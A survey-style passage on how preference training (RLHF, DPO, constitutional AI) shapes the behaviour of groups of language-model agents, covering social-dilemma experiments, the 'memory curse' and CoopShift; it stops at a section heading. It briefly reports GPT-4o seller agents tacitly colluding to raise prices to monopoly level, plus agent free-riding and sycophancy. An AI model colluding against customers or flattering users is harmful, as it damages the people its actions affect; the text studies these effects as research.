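# Game theory and sociology in the study of groups of AI agents trained on human feedback

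## Agents trained on human feedback, and why to study them in groups

In recent years, researchers have begun to study groups of AI agents using game theory and sociology, two established ways of analysing how decision-makers affect one another. An agent here is a language model that takes actions or sends messages based on its instructions and what it has observed. Most agents run on models trained on human judgements of which answers are better. Developers usually test these models one at a time, but agents increasingly share codebases, markets and tasks. Researchers therefore study when agents in groups cooperate, how they settle on conventions and opinions, how information spreads among them, and who is responsible for what they do together.

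### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which its developer has trained only to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, given the text so far. This training gives the model broad knowledge but no particular tendency to help anyone. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as many web pages do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls all later training "post-training". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known method, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps.

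The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example answers that show the desired behaviour. A team of about 40 contractors wrote many of these examples, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts. SFT depends on someone being able to write a good answer. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. The second step uses such comparisons.

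In that step, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then fitted a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

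$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Those labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues claim only alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

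The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. Formally, it looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model's probabilities over answers) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, or produce only a few high-scoring ones.

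The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO compares the probability of an action after an update with its probability before. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. On seven robot tasks, this band gave an average normalised score of 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no limit. The band restrains each update, while the penalty above restrains the total distance from the SFT model.

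The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It had a large effect on single answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, that awkward extra term cancels. What remains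 is a loss that one can minimise directly on pairs of preferred answers $y_w$ and rejected answers $y_l$:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

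Comparisons can also come from a model instead of human judges. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a list of roughly ten written principles. First, a model answers a prompt designed to elicit harm, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it, sometimes repeatedly. The developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. The developers train a preference model on these AI preferences and on human preferences about helpfulness, then apply reinforcement learning as before. People still choose the principles, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, observes. The survey also advises judging these methods one by one, because they differ in data, objective and implementation. This advice applies to studies of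 groups too, since a finding about agents trained with PPO may not hold for agents trained with DPO.

### One answer, one user

The training signal in all these methods nearly always rates one answer to one user. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a "bandit", which presents a prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The reward does not depend on whether the user acts on the answer or another model copies it. DPO trains on pairs of answers to a single prompt, and the AI judge in constitutional AI also compares two replies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists RLHF and constitutional AI among the methods designed with a single powerful system in mind.

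There are exceptions of growing importance. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) covers training in which a model acts over many steps to maximize the sum of its rewards, as well as versions in which several agents pursue a common return. In SPIRAL, for example, a model plays zero-sum games against itself over many turns, which also improves its mathematical reasoning. But a reward for winning a game or finishing a task does not measure whether a group of agents behaved well towards one another or towards the people they affect.

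### From one model to many agents

A model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model receives instructions and observations and outputs an action, such as a command, a message or a move in a game. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. Agents form a group when one agent's actions become part of what another observes, whether through a shared task, a game, a communication network or an online platform.

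Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The developers made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers, but gave no other guidance on how to organise. The agents received 60 statements to prove, along with 47 lemmas from an earlier formalisation. They shared a code repository and a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. In the earlier formalisation, dozens of agents had at first lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The remedy was a change in their surroundings, a platform with a shared record of which statements still needed proof.

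A team of this kind has one goal and a proof checker that settles disputes, but many groups have neither. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) cites products in which each person's agent adds to one group food order or works in a channel that a whole team shares. Each agent acts for its own user but uses something the others use too. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but they have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

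### Game theory: best response and equilibrium

Game theory gives an exact description of such situations. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A player's best response is the strategy that earns the highest payoff given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response at once. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, state the condition for any number of players. Write $s_i$ for the strategy of player $i$, $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else, and $u_i$ for the payoff that player $i$ receives. The players are in equilibrium when nobody would gain by switching alone to some other strategy $s_i'$:

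$$u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \leq u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } s_i'$$

Suppose two players each hold $100 and choose how much to put into a common pot, which grows by a factor of 1.3 before the players split it equally. A dollar in the pot costs its owner a dollar and returns 65 cents. The best response is therefore to contribute nothing, whatever the other player does, and the only equilibrium leaves both with $100. Had both contributed everything, each would have finished with $130. (This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.)

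An equilibrium is thus stable, but not necessarily good for the players or unique. If two agents must save their work in the same file format, every available format is an equilibrium, and we cannot tell from the definition alone which one they will adopt. In experiments with language models, the payoffs are usually numbers in a prompt that the models were not rewarded for maximising during training, so equilibrium works better as a benchmark for observed behaviour than as a forecast.

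Game theory is also used to design preference training, which is easy to confuse with its use in studying groups of agents. Much of the work that Cai and colleagues survey treats preference training as a game between two candidate policies, in which a policy wins a comparison when people prefer its answer to the other's. Under suitable assumptions, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. This guarantee applies to answers to prompts and doesn't establish how copies of the resulting model will treat one another.

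### Sociology: networks and the step from individuals to groups

Sociologists use different terms. Influence is a change in one party's views or conduct that another party causes. Norms are shared expectations about how to behave, often with a penalty for breaking them, and roles are the expectations attached to a position, such as lead or helper. A network shows who can affect whom, with agents as nodes and the connections between them as links. A node's degree is the number of links it has, which depends on what counts as a link. If only reporting lines count, the lead of the Fermat team has degree 999 and each helper has degree 1. If the database links every pair of agents that can read each other's notes, all 1,000 agents have degree 999.

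The micro-to-macro problem underlies these terms. It is the old problem of how to get from the behavior of individuals to the outcome for the group. Simply adding up individual behavior often gives the wrong answer. For example, an agent that recommends the quietest road gives each driver good advice, but if every driver's agent recommends the same road, it fills with traffic. Rating a single recommendation can't reveal this problem, because it arises from how many agents make the same recommendation at once. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing who is connected to whom, what each can observe, and in what order they act.

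### From AI "societies" to an interactionist approach

Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) made an early call to study language models in these terms in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*. They placed ten copies of Claude 2.1 at a simulated cocktail party, with no assigned roles or goals, and let them invite one another to talk over 30 rounds. The agents started out identical but became a differentiated group, increasingly returning to familiar partners. Pairs that often talked to each other drifted towards subjects of their own, while the conversations of less frequent partners grew more alike.

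The same team then used the common-pot game described above. Agents with no history contributed $72.50 on average, well above the equilibrium of zero. Two agents from the party who knew each other well gave $87.80, and two who had never spoken gave $97. Attending the party seems to have raised contributions, but trust between acquaintances can't be the whole explanation, since the strangers gave more. With only two pairs from one small population, the experiment is suggestive at best. Lai and colleagues also noticed that the agents' conversations were relentlessly positive, even sycophantic, and attributed this to training, so the agents' behavior seems to reflect both their training and their time at the party.

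*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate those two contributions. The term "interactionist" comes from a long debate in psychology over whether people act as they do because of stable traits (the "person") or circumstances (the "situation"). Interactionists hold that behaviour depends on how the two combine. For a language-model agent, the person is what pre-training, SFT and RLHF have encoded in the model's parameters, and the situation is the prompt, the role, the history of interaction and the other agents present.

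In their formal model, the circularity arises because every agent is both a source and a receiver of information. At each step, an exchange function takes the internal states of all the agents and determines what information each receives. Each agent then forms a new state from that information and its own view of the environment. In older research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents typically started with no knowledge and changed their parameters as they interacted. Language-model agents start with extensive knowledge of social life and usually keep their parameters fixed. They adapt only through the text in their context, so a habit acquired in one group may disappear when the agent moves to another without its records.

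Ferrarotti and colleagues want researchers to borrow tools as well as ideas. For instance, researchers could use information theory to test whether one agent's messages help predict another's. Causal inference is harder in groups because ordinary trials rely on the assumption that treating one subject doesn't affect the others, which fails when agents interact. But an experimenter can replay a conversation between agents with a single message changed, which is impossible with people.

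Some critics of the proposal argue that language models lack native social behaviour, and that it would be better to train them explicitly for interaction than to build new theories around current models. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that such training is one design choice among several and that its effects on groups would still need study, which seems right. Another objection is that models trained to satisfy similar preferences will all behave alike, so groups of them will rarely behave unexpectedly. The cocktail party is evidence against this, as are experiments in which populations developed a collective bias that their members lacked individually. A third objection is that agents still fail at simple tasks and that single agents often outperform teams. The Fermat proof has weakened that objection, at least for work that can be divided into parts a computer can check.

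The 2026 paper proposes a research programme and reports no new experiments, but it suggests a usable design. Researchers can find the effect of the person, here the model, by replacing a base model with its SFT or preference-trained version while keeping the prompts, roles and network the same. They can find the effect of the situation by keeping the model and rearranging the group. Because person and situation may interact, researchers have to compare training methods in more than one kind of group.

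## Cooperation in social dilemmas and how training changes it

Researchers who compare models at different stages of training often have them play social dilemmas, such as the common-pot game described earlier. They usually measure the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent takes the action that helps the group but leaves the agent itself worse off.

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two cooperators get 2 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player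 does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

### A public goods game with four players

Economists call the common-pot game a public goods game, and it works with any number of players. Suppose four players have one unit each to keep or contribute, and the pot doubles before they split it. If $k$ players contribute, player $i$ receives

$$u_i = 1 - c_i + \frac{2k}{4}$$

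where $c_i$ is 1 if that player contributed and 0 otherwise. If all four contribute, each gets 2. If nobody does, each keeps 1. A lone defector among three contributors keeps one unit and collects another 1.5 from the pot, for a total of 2.5, while the contributors get 1.5 each. A lone contributor fares worst, with 0.5.

Each unit contributed to the pot returns half a unit to every player. The contributor therefore loses half a unit, whatever the others do, while the group gains one unit overall. Economists call the return to each player the marginal per-capita return, which is the multiplier divided by the number of players. The game is a social dilemma when this return is below 1 but the multiplier is above 1. The closer the return is to 1, the less a player loses by contributing.

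### What a cooperation rate can hide

Cooperation is different from coordination. In the stag hunt, a coordination game, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to go for the stag does best to join in, so neither is tempted to exploit the other, but each risks that the other will hunt hare instead. Language models seem to differ much less in coordination than in cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

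A high cooperation rate can also come from unconditional kindness. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe OpenAI's GPT-4o as "nice but naïve". They estimated from its choices that its aversion to being better off than its partner was almost three times as strong as people's. But its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, and they had little to do with what it expected its partner to do. Copies of such a model would cooperate well with one another, but a partner that defected could exploit them indefinitely.

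A model may also cooperate or defect because it is following instructions. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) found that standing instructions could override a model's default cooperation in a trust game but had much less effect in chess. When a model cooperates because of an instruction to cooperate, or defects because of an instruction to win, its behavior reveals little about how training has changed it.

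Finally, cooperation among players may harm everyone else. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation in which two agents repeatedly set prices as competing sellers, with instructions not to undermine profits. Agents running on GPT-4o gradually raised their prices to the level a monopolist would charge, and at times above it, without exchanging messages. The sellers were cooperating with each other, but from their customers' perspective this was collusion. A cooperation rate covers only the players, so researchers need to assess separately whether their cooperation is desirable.

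### When repetition makes cooperation worthwhile

In a single round of the public goods game, a player who cares only about points should contribute nothing. This changes if the same players expect to meet again. Let $\delta$ be the probability, after each round, that the game continues. Suppose every player contributes until someone withholds, then withholds forever, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger.

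A player who keeps to the rule earns 2 in every round, for an expected total of $2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots$, or $2/(1-\delta)$. A player who withholds earns 2.5 once. After that, nobody contributes, so the same player earns 1 in each remaining round. Contributing is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 2.5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $2 \geq 2.5 - 1.5\delta$, so $\delta \geq 1/3$. When $\delta = 1/3$, the average number of further rounds is one half. Withholding gains half a unit now and loses one unit in each later round, so the expected loss equals the gain. The punishment is also credible, because a player who contributes while the others withhold gets 0.5 instead of 1.

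For $n$ players and a per-capita return of $\alpha$, the same steps give a threshold of $(1-\alpha)/((n-1)\alpha)$. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that repetition can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the one-round game, provided another round is likely enough. But permanent defection remains an equilibrium, so repetition doesn't guarantee that selfish players will cooperate.

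Two further points matter for the experiments. First, the argument for contributing fails if the players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the final round, so nobody loses anything by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Second, grim triggers require players to remember only the previous round. If players contribute only when everyone contributed in that round, one defection makes everyone withhold in the next round and in every round after it.

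### The memory curse

In theory, then, players need to see only one past round, and seeing more should do no harm. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that seeing more does considerable harm for many language models. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, and told them that another round was 99% likely and that they should aim for long-term rewards. They tested seven open models on four games, with 0 to 80 past rounds in the prompt.

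When the models saw no previous rounds, most defected in the public goods game and in the trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and another whether to share the proceeds. Showing them one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, as the theory suggests. With more rounds visible, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, which Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time with two visible rounds and 21% with eighty. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher.

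In the trust game, what the record contained mattered more than its length. When the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, this restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models they tested. Models sometimes defect at random, because software samples their answers. A long record keeps such a defection in the prompt for dozens of rounds, along with any retaliation it provoked, whereas a short record soon drops it.

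The models also wrote out their reasoning before each move, and Liu and colleagues counted the words they used. With longer records of past rounds, words about trust and lasting cooperation became rarer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. Cooperation usually declined less when the models answered without written reasoning. The most extreme case was Llama-3.3-70B in the game that was hardest for it. With 80 visible rounds, it always cooperated if it answered directly but only 7% of the time if it reasoned first.

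To test whether the style of reasoning caused cooperation or only accompanied it, the team fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its contributions rose from 50% to nearly 100%. Cooperation also rose in three games the model was not trained on, including from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning and ignored the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate as much as to look ahead. Its near-perfect cooperation was also with copies of itself, so it doesn't show whether the model would stop giving to a partner that never gave anything back.

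### CoopShift: the same models before and after training

All of these models except the fine-tuned Mistral were finished products, so the experiments couldn't show which part of their training made them vulnerable. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this question in seven lineages, each a family of models descended from one base model. From each lineage they tested the base model, the SFT model, and a model with further preference or reward training, labeled "Aligned". Four of the Aligned models were trained with DPO, two with RLHF, and one, DeepSeekMath, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. All 21 models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

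The models played seven games under 84 sets of payoffs. Three of the games were the public goods game, a trust game, and a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up points so that the others gain some. In the common-pool game, players decide how much to take from a shared resource, and each unit yields less as the total taken rises. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but each volunteer bears the full cost. The assurance game is a three-player stag hunt. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. The volunteer's dilemma and the assurance game are not social dilemmas in the strict sense, because a player's best choice depends on what the others do.

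In the main experiment, copies of one model played each other for 200 rounds, with a visible history of at most the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. The prompts gave the chance of another round as 99% and included an instruction to seek high long-run earnings. These conditions favor cooperation. The harshest version of the public goods game had three players and a per-capita return of 0.4, which gives a threshold of 75% by the formula above.

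Liu and colleagues averaged the results over the six games in which players have two options, leaving out the traveller's dilemma. Going from 2 to 40 visible rounds lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in SFT models and 11 points in Aligned models. Cooperation fell in all seven SFT models and all seven Aligned models, but rose slightly or held steady in five of the base models. SFT added about 7 points to the decline, and the later training added less than 3. With only seven lineages, the smaller effect of the later training could be due to chance.

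Most of the change was already present once the models had learned from example answers, so training with human preferences is not the main cause of the memory curse. Comparing only a base model with a finished assistant can't reveal this, because it combines the effects of every training stage in between.

Training also changed how much the models cooperated overall. The table gives cooperation rates with 40 visible rounds, averaged over the seven lineages. In each cell, the first number is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and the second for the least favourable.

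| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% → 57% | 43% → 34% | 42% → 31% |
| Common pool | 68% → 66% | 31% → 27% | 24% → 20% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54% → 54% | 16% → 13% | 12% → 9% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 81% → 70% | 52% → 42% | 46% → 34% |
| Assurance | 87% → 87% | 81% → 75% | 85% → 76% |

The trained models cooperated less than the base models in every row, by a wide margin in most games. They also reacted more to the payoffs. When the return on contributions in the public goods game fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the fitted decline in contributions was 3 points for base models and about 10 for both SFT and Aligned models. In the public goods game and the three-player prisoner's dilemma, where each act of cooperation adds a fixed amount to the group's total, the trained groups also earned less on average. Less volunteering doesn't always reduce the group's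 earnings, since a second volunteer adds cost and no benefit. In the traveller's dilemma, the trained models cooperated more than the base models by making higher claims.

The base models' high average cooperation rates are poor evidence of a tendency to cooperate, since a model can easily look cooperative while ignoring the payoffs. In the public goods game, three of the seven base models contributed at least 98% of the time regardless of the return, and another stayed at about 48%, close to chance. If a model also ignores its partners' past moves, a longer record of them can't reduce its cooperation much. A plausible explanation is that SFT taught the models to use the information in the prompt, including the payoffs and their partners' past defections. Some base models did respond to history, however. The InternLM2 base model's cooperation fell by 8 points with the longer record, a larger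 drop than in either of its trained successors.

### One decision or two hundred

CoopShift shows that testing a model with a single question, as is usual, can give a misleading picture of how it cooperates. When agents played the public goods game as a single decision with no history, Aligned models contributed 9 points more often than SFT models. Over 200 rounds with 40 visible, they contributed about 1 point less often. In the common-pool game, Aligned models went from 3 points ahead of SFT models to 7 points behind. The comparison also shifted against the Aligned model in every lineage in the volunteer's dilemma, but it shifted slightly in the Aligned models' favor in the trust game.

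Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback process in which an agent gives less after a partner defects, and the partner may then give less in return. If neither readily starts giving again, copies of a model that is only slightly quicker to withdraw may end up as a much less cooperative group. This is an example of the micro-to-macro problem, because the group's outcome cannot be seen in a single decision.

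A drawback of self-play is that replacing an SFT model with an Aligned one changes the player, its partners and the history they produce all at once. The team therefore also gave SFT and Aligned models identical records from earlier public goods games and asked for one decision. When another round was likely, showing the record rather than hiding it lowered contributions by 16 points in SFT models and 22 in Aligned models. When the prompt announced a final round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. The record thus affected Aligned models more than SFT models when another round was likely and less in a final round, but the results varied so much between lineages that this reversal is uncertain.

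### How far the lineages differ

Averages over seven lineages hide large differences between them. In the public goods game with 40 visible rounds, DeepSeekMath's contributions fell from about 99% in the base model to 36% after SFT and 4% after reinforcement learning, while Zephyr's rose from 48% in the base model to between 84% and 91% after DPO. Lineage accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in SFT's effect on contributions, and differences in payoffs accounted for the rest.

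The memory curse also varied. It lowered cooperation in SmolLM2 by 16 points after SFT and 18 after DPO, but in Zephyr by only 2 and 4. In OLMo, DPO reduced the decline from 14 points to 9. Four of the Aligned models were trained with the same algorithm, but its effect differed among them. The examples and preferences that developers choose probably matter at least as much as whether they use DPO or RLHF, but this comparison can't separate these factors because each lineage has its own data.

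Training after the preference stage can also change cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade, a model lineage from Nvidia, through seven stages. After RLHF, its developers used reinforcement learning to make it follow explicit instructions about its answers. This raised average cooperation with 40 visible rounds by 15 points in five of the games, to above the base model's level. Cooperation stayed near that level after later training on mathematics and programming.

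The curse remained, and over the six two-option games a longer record reduced cooperation more in every trained version than in the base model. As cooperation recovered, it also became less sensitive to payoffs. After RLHF, cooperation was 13 points lower under the least favourable payoffs than under the most favourable, but after the instruction-following stage it hardly differed between them. A higher cooperation rate may therefore mean that a model responds less to the stakes, which raises the problem of unconditional kindness again.

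### Larger models from different developers

These lineages are far smaller than the models that companies deploy as agents, and results for larger commercial models differ considerably. Affonso found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

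Successive models from one developer could differ just as much. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but was 48% in the larger GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that replaces a model with its successor could therefore get one that negotiates very differently, even if the new model scores higher on all the usual benchmarks.

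The overall ranking needs some care because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as fixed strategies. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. An agent that returns cooperation will cooperate more with cooperative partners, so the averages depend partly on the opponents. Rates that take the opponent's last move into account are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% after a defection. For GPT-5 Nano the figures were 2% and 1%, so more cooperative opponents would not have raised its average much.

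The models also differed in how they treated the last of ten rounds, which the prompt had announced. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, perhaps because of constitutional AI, but concedes that they may not apply backward induction. Deciding between these explanations would take something like CoopShift's design, since comparing finished models isn't enough.

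The prompt also matters. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points and had it play each game once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time. Affonso had found that the same Claude model cooperated around 70% of the time in games that mostly lasted ten rounds. Much of the cooperation returned when Tewolde and colleagues repeated their games, with an 80% chance of another round, and let the models see three rounds of history. Average earnings rose from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is what the players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

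The high cooperation in one study is compatible with the universal defection in the other. Both results are what one would expect if these models can adjust to the situation, as the interactionist view holds. A statement such as "Claude cooperates 70% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the instructions, the partners and the number of rounds.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

Other research attributes lower cooperation to reasoning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. They could choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The prompts did not suggest any goal.

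Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment with a similar design. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 on average, and in 69% of its decisions it gave no more than a quarter of its tokens. Its written explanations described free-riding as the way to maximise its own gain. The o3-mini models contributed 9 to 13 tokens. The difference between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely remained when the payoffs were changed and when the game was told as a story.

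These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results cast doubt on a general conflict between reasoning and cooperation. In CoopEval's one-shot games, Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning on or off, and Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model, also defected. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train nearly all models on written reasoning, so even models that answer immediately behave like reasoning models.

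Reasoning can also lead to cooperation. In CoopEval's repeated games, models often justified cooperating by their own long-term gain, which is the argument behind the one-third threshold. In the memory-curse experiments, written reasoning often made long records more damaging to cooperation, but the models that best sustained cooperation wrote more about the future. The effect seems to depend on whether the reasoning stops at the current round or extends to later ones.

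### Are the models reciting textbook games?

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, articles and web pages, so a language model might recognise the game and repeat what people usually write about it. Its choices would then reveal little about how it responds to incentives. Some evidence supports this concern. Models in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the game's frequency in the training data may be one reason. GPT-4o's indifference to payoffs also looks more like a stock answer than a calculation.

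Affonso disguised the game by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with random pairs of letters and shuffling their order. This prevents a model from reacting to the words, but a capable model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. Changing the payoffs while keeping the game's structure is a better test, because a memorised answer should stay the same. In CoopShift, trained models cooperated less as cooperation became less rewarding, but the effect was modest. In the public goods game, cooperation fell by about 10 points when the private cost of contributing tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 of a unit.

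Models' reactions to a changed opponent or record of past play are stronger evidence against pure recitation, because a model that only recited an answer to "the trust game" would not react to either change. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. When a cooperative opponent switched to defecting halfway through, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20%. (They also compared models with people, but they had only ten participants and made conflicting statements about who adapted faster.) In the memory-curse experiments, models playing under the same rules made very different choices depending on whether the record was genuine or full of invented cooperation.

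In CoopShift's final-round test, the models responded to the record of earlier play even though it didn't change their incentives. Contributing lost a player the same number of points whatever had happened before, and no rounds followed. A player who cared only about points would have contributed nothing, with or without the record. The models contributed about 35% of the time with the record and considerably more often without it. They seem to have been reciprocating, or imitating the pattern in front of them, when neither could gain them points. People often do the same, so this is hardly a sign of malfunction, but it limits how well game theory can predict what the models will do.

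Tests of how models respond to the prospect of future rounds have given mixed results. When Liu and colleagues replaced the announcement of a final round with a 99% chance of another round, restraint in the common-pool game rose by 15 points, while contributions in the public goods game hardly changed. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma was about the same at a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of another round. This is not good evidence for recitation, because with their payoffs the grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any chance of 50% or more. Even rational players would have had no reason to behave differently across the range tested.

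The strict form of the recitation objection therefore fails, because the models react to partners, records and, to some extent, payoffs. A weaker form survives, because they often react less to incentives than a player trying to maximise points would. Training can change this. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to be selfish, it remained insensitive to payoffs, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of payoff-maximising choices brought its actions into line with its expectations about its partner. They also propose testing models on combinations of payoffs and settings that developers haven't seen, so that a model can't pass by recognising a famous game and playing it "fairly". The four-player game above would allow a particularly clear test, because raising the chance of another round from 20% to 50% would cross the one-third threshold and give agents that understood their incentives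 a reason to start contributing.

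## Reciprocity, reputation and the selection of strategies

Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile only if the same agents keep meeting, and many won't. An agent that buys office supplies may deal only once with each of hundreds of sellers' agents, so none of them can reward or punish it in a later round. Cooperation between strangers therefore needs some support other than repetition.

### Repayment, reputation and enforcement

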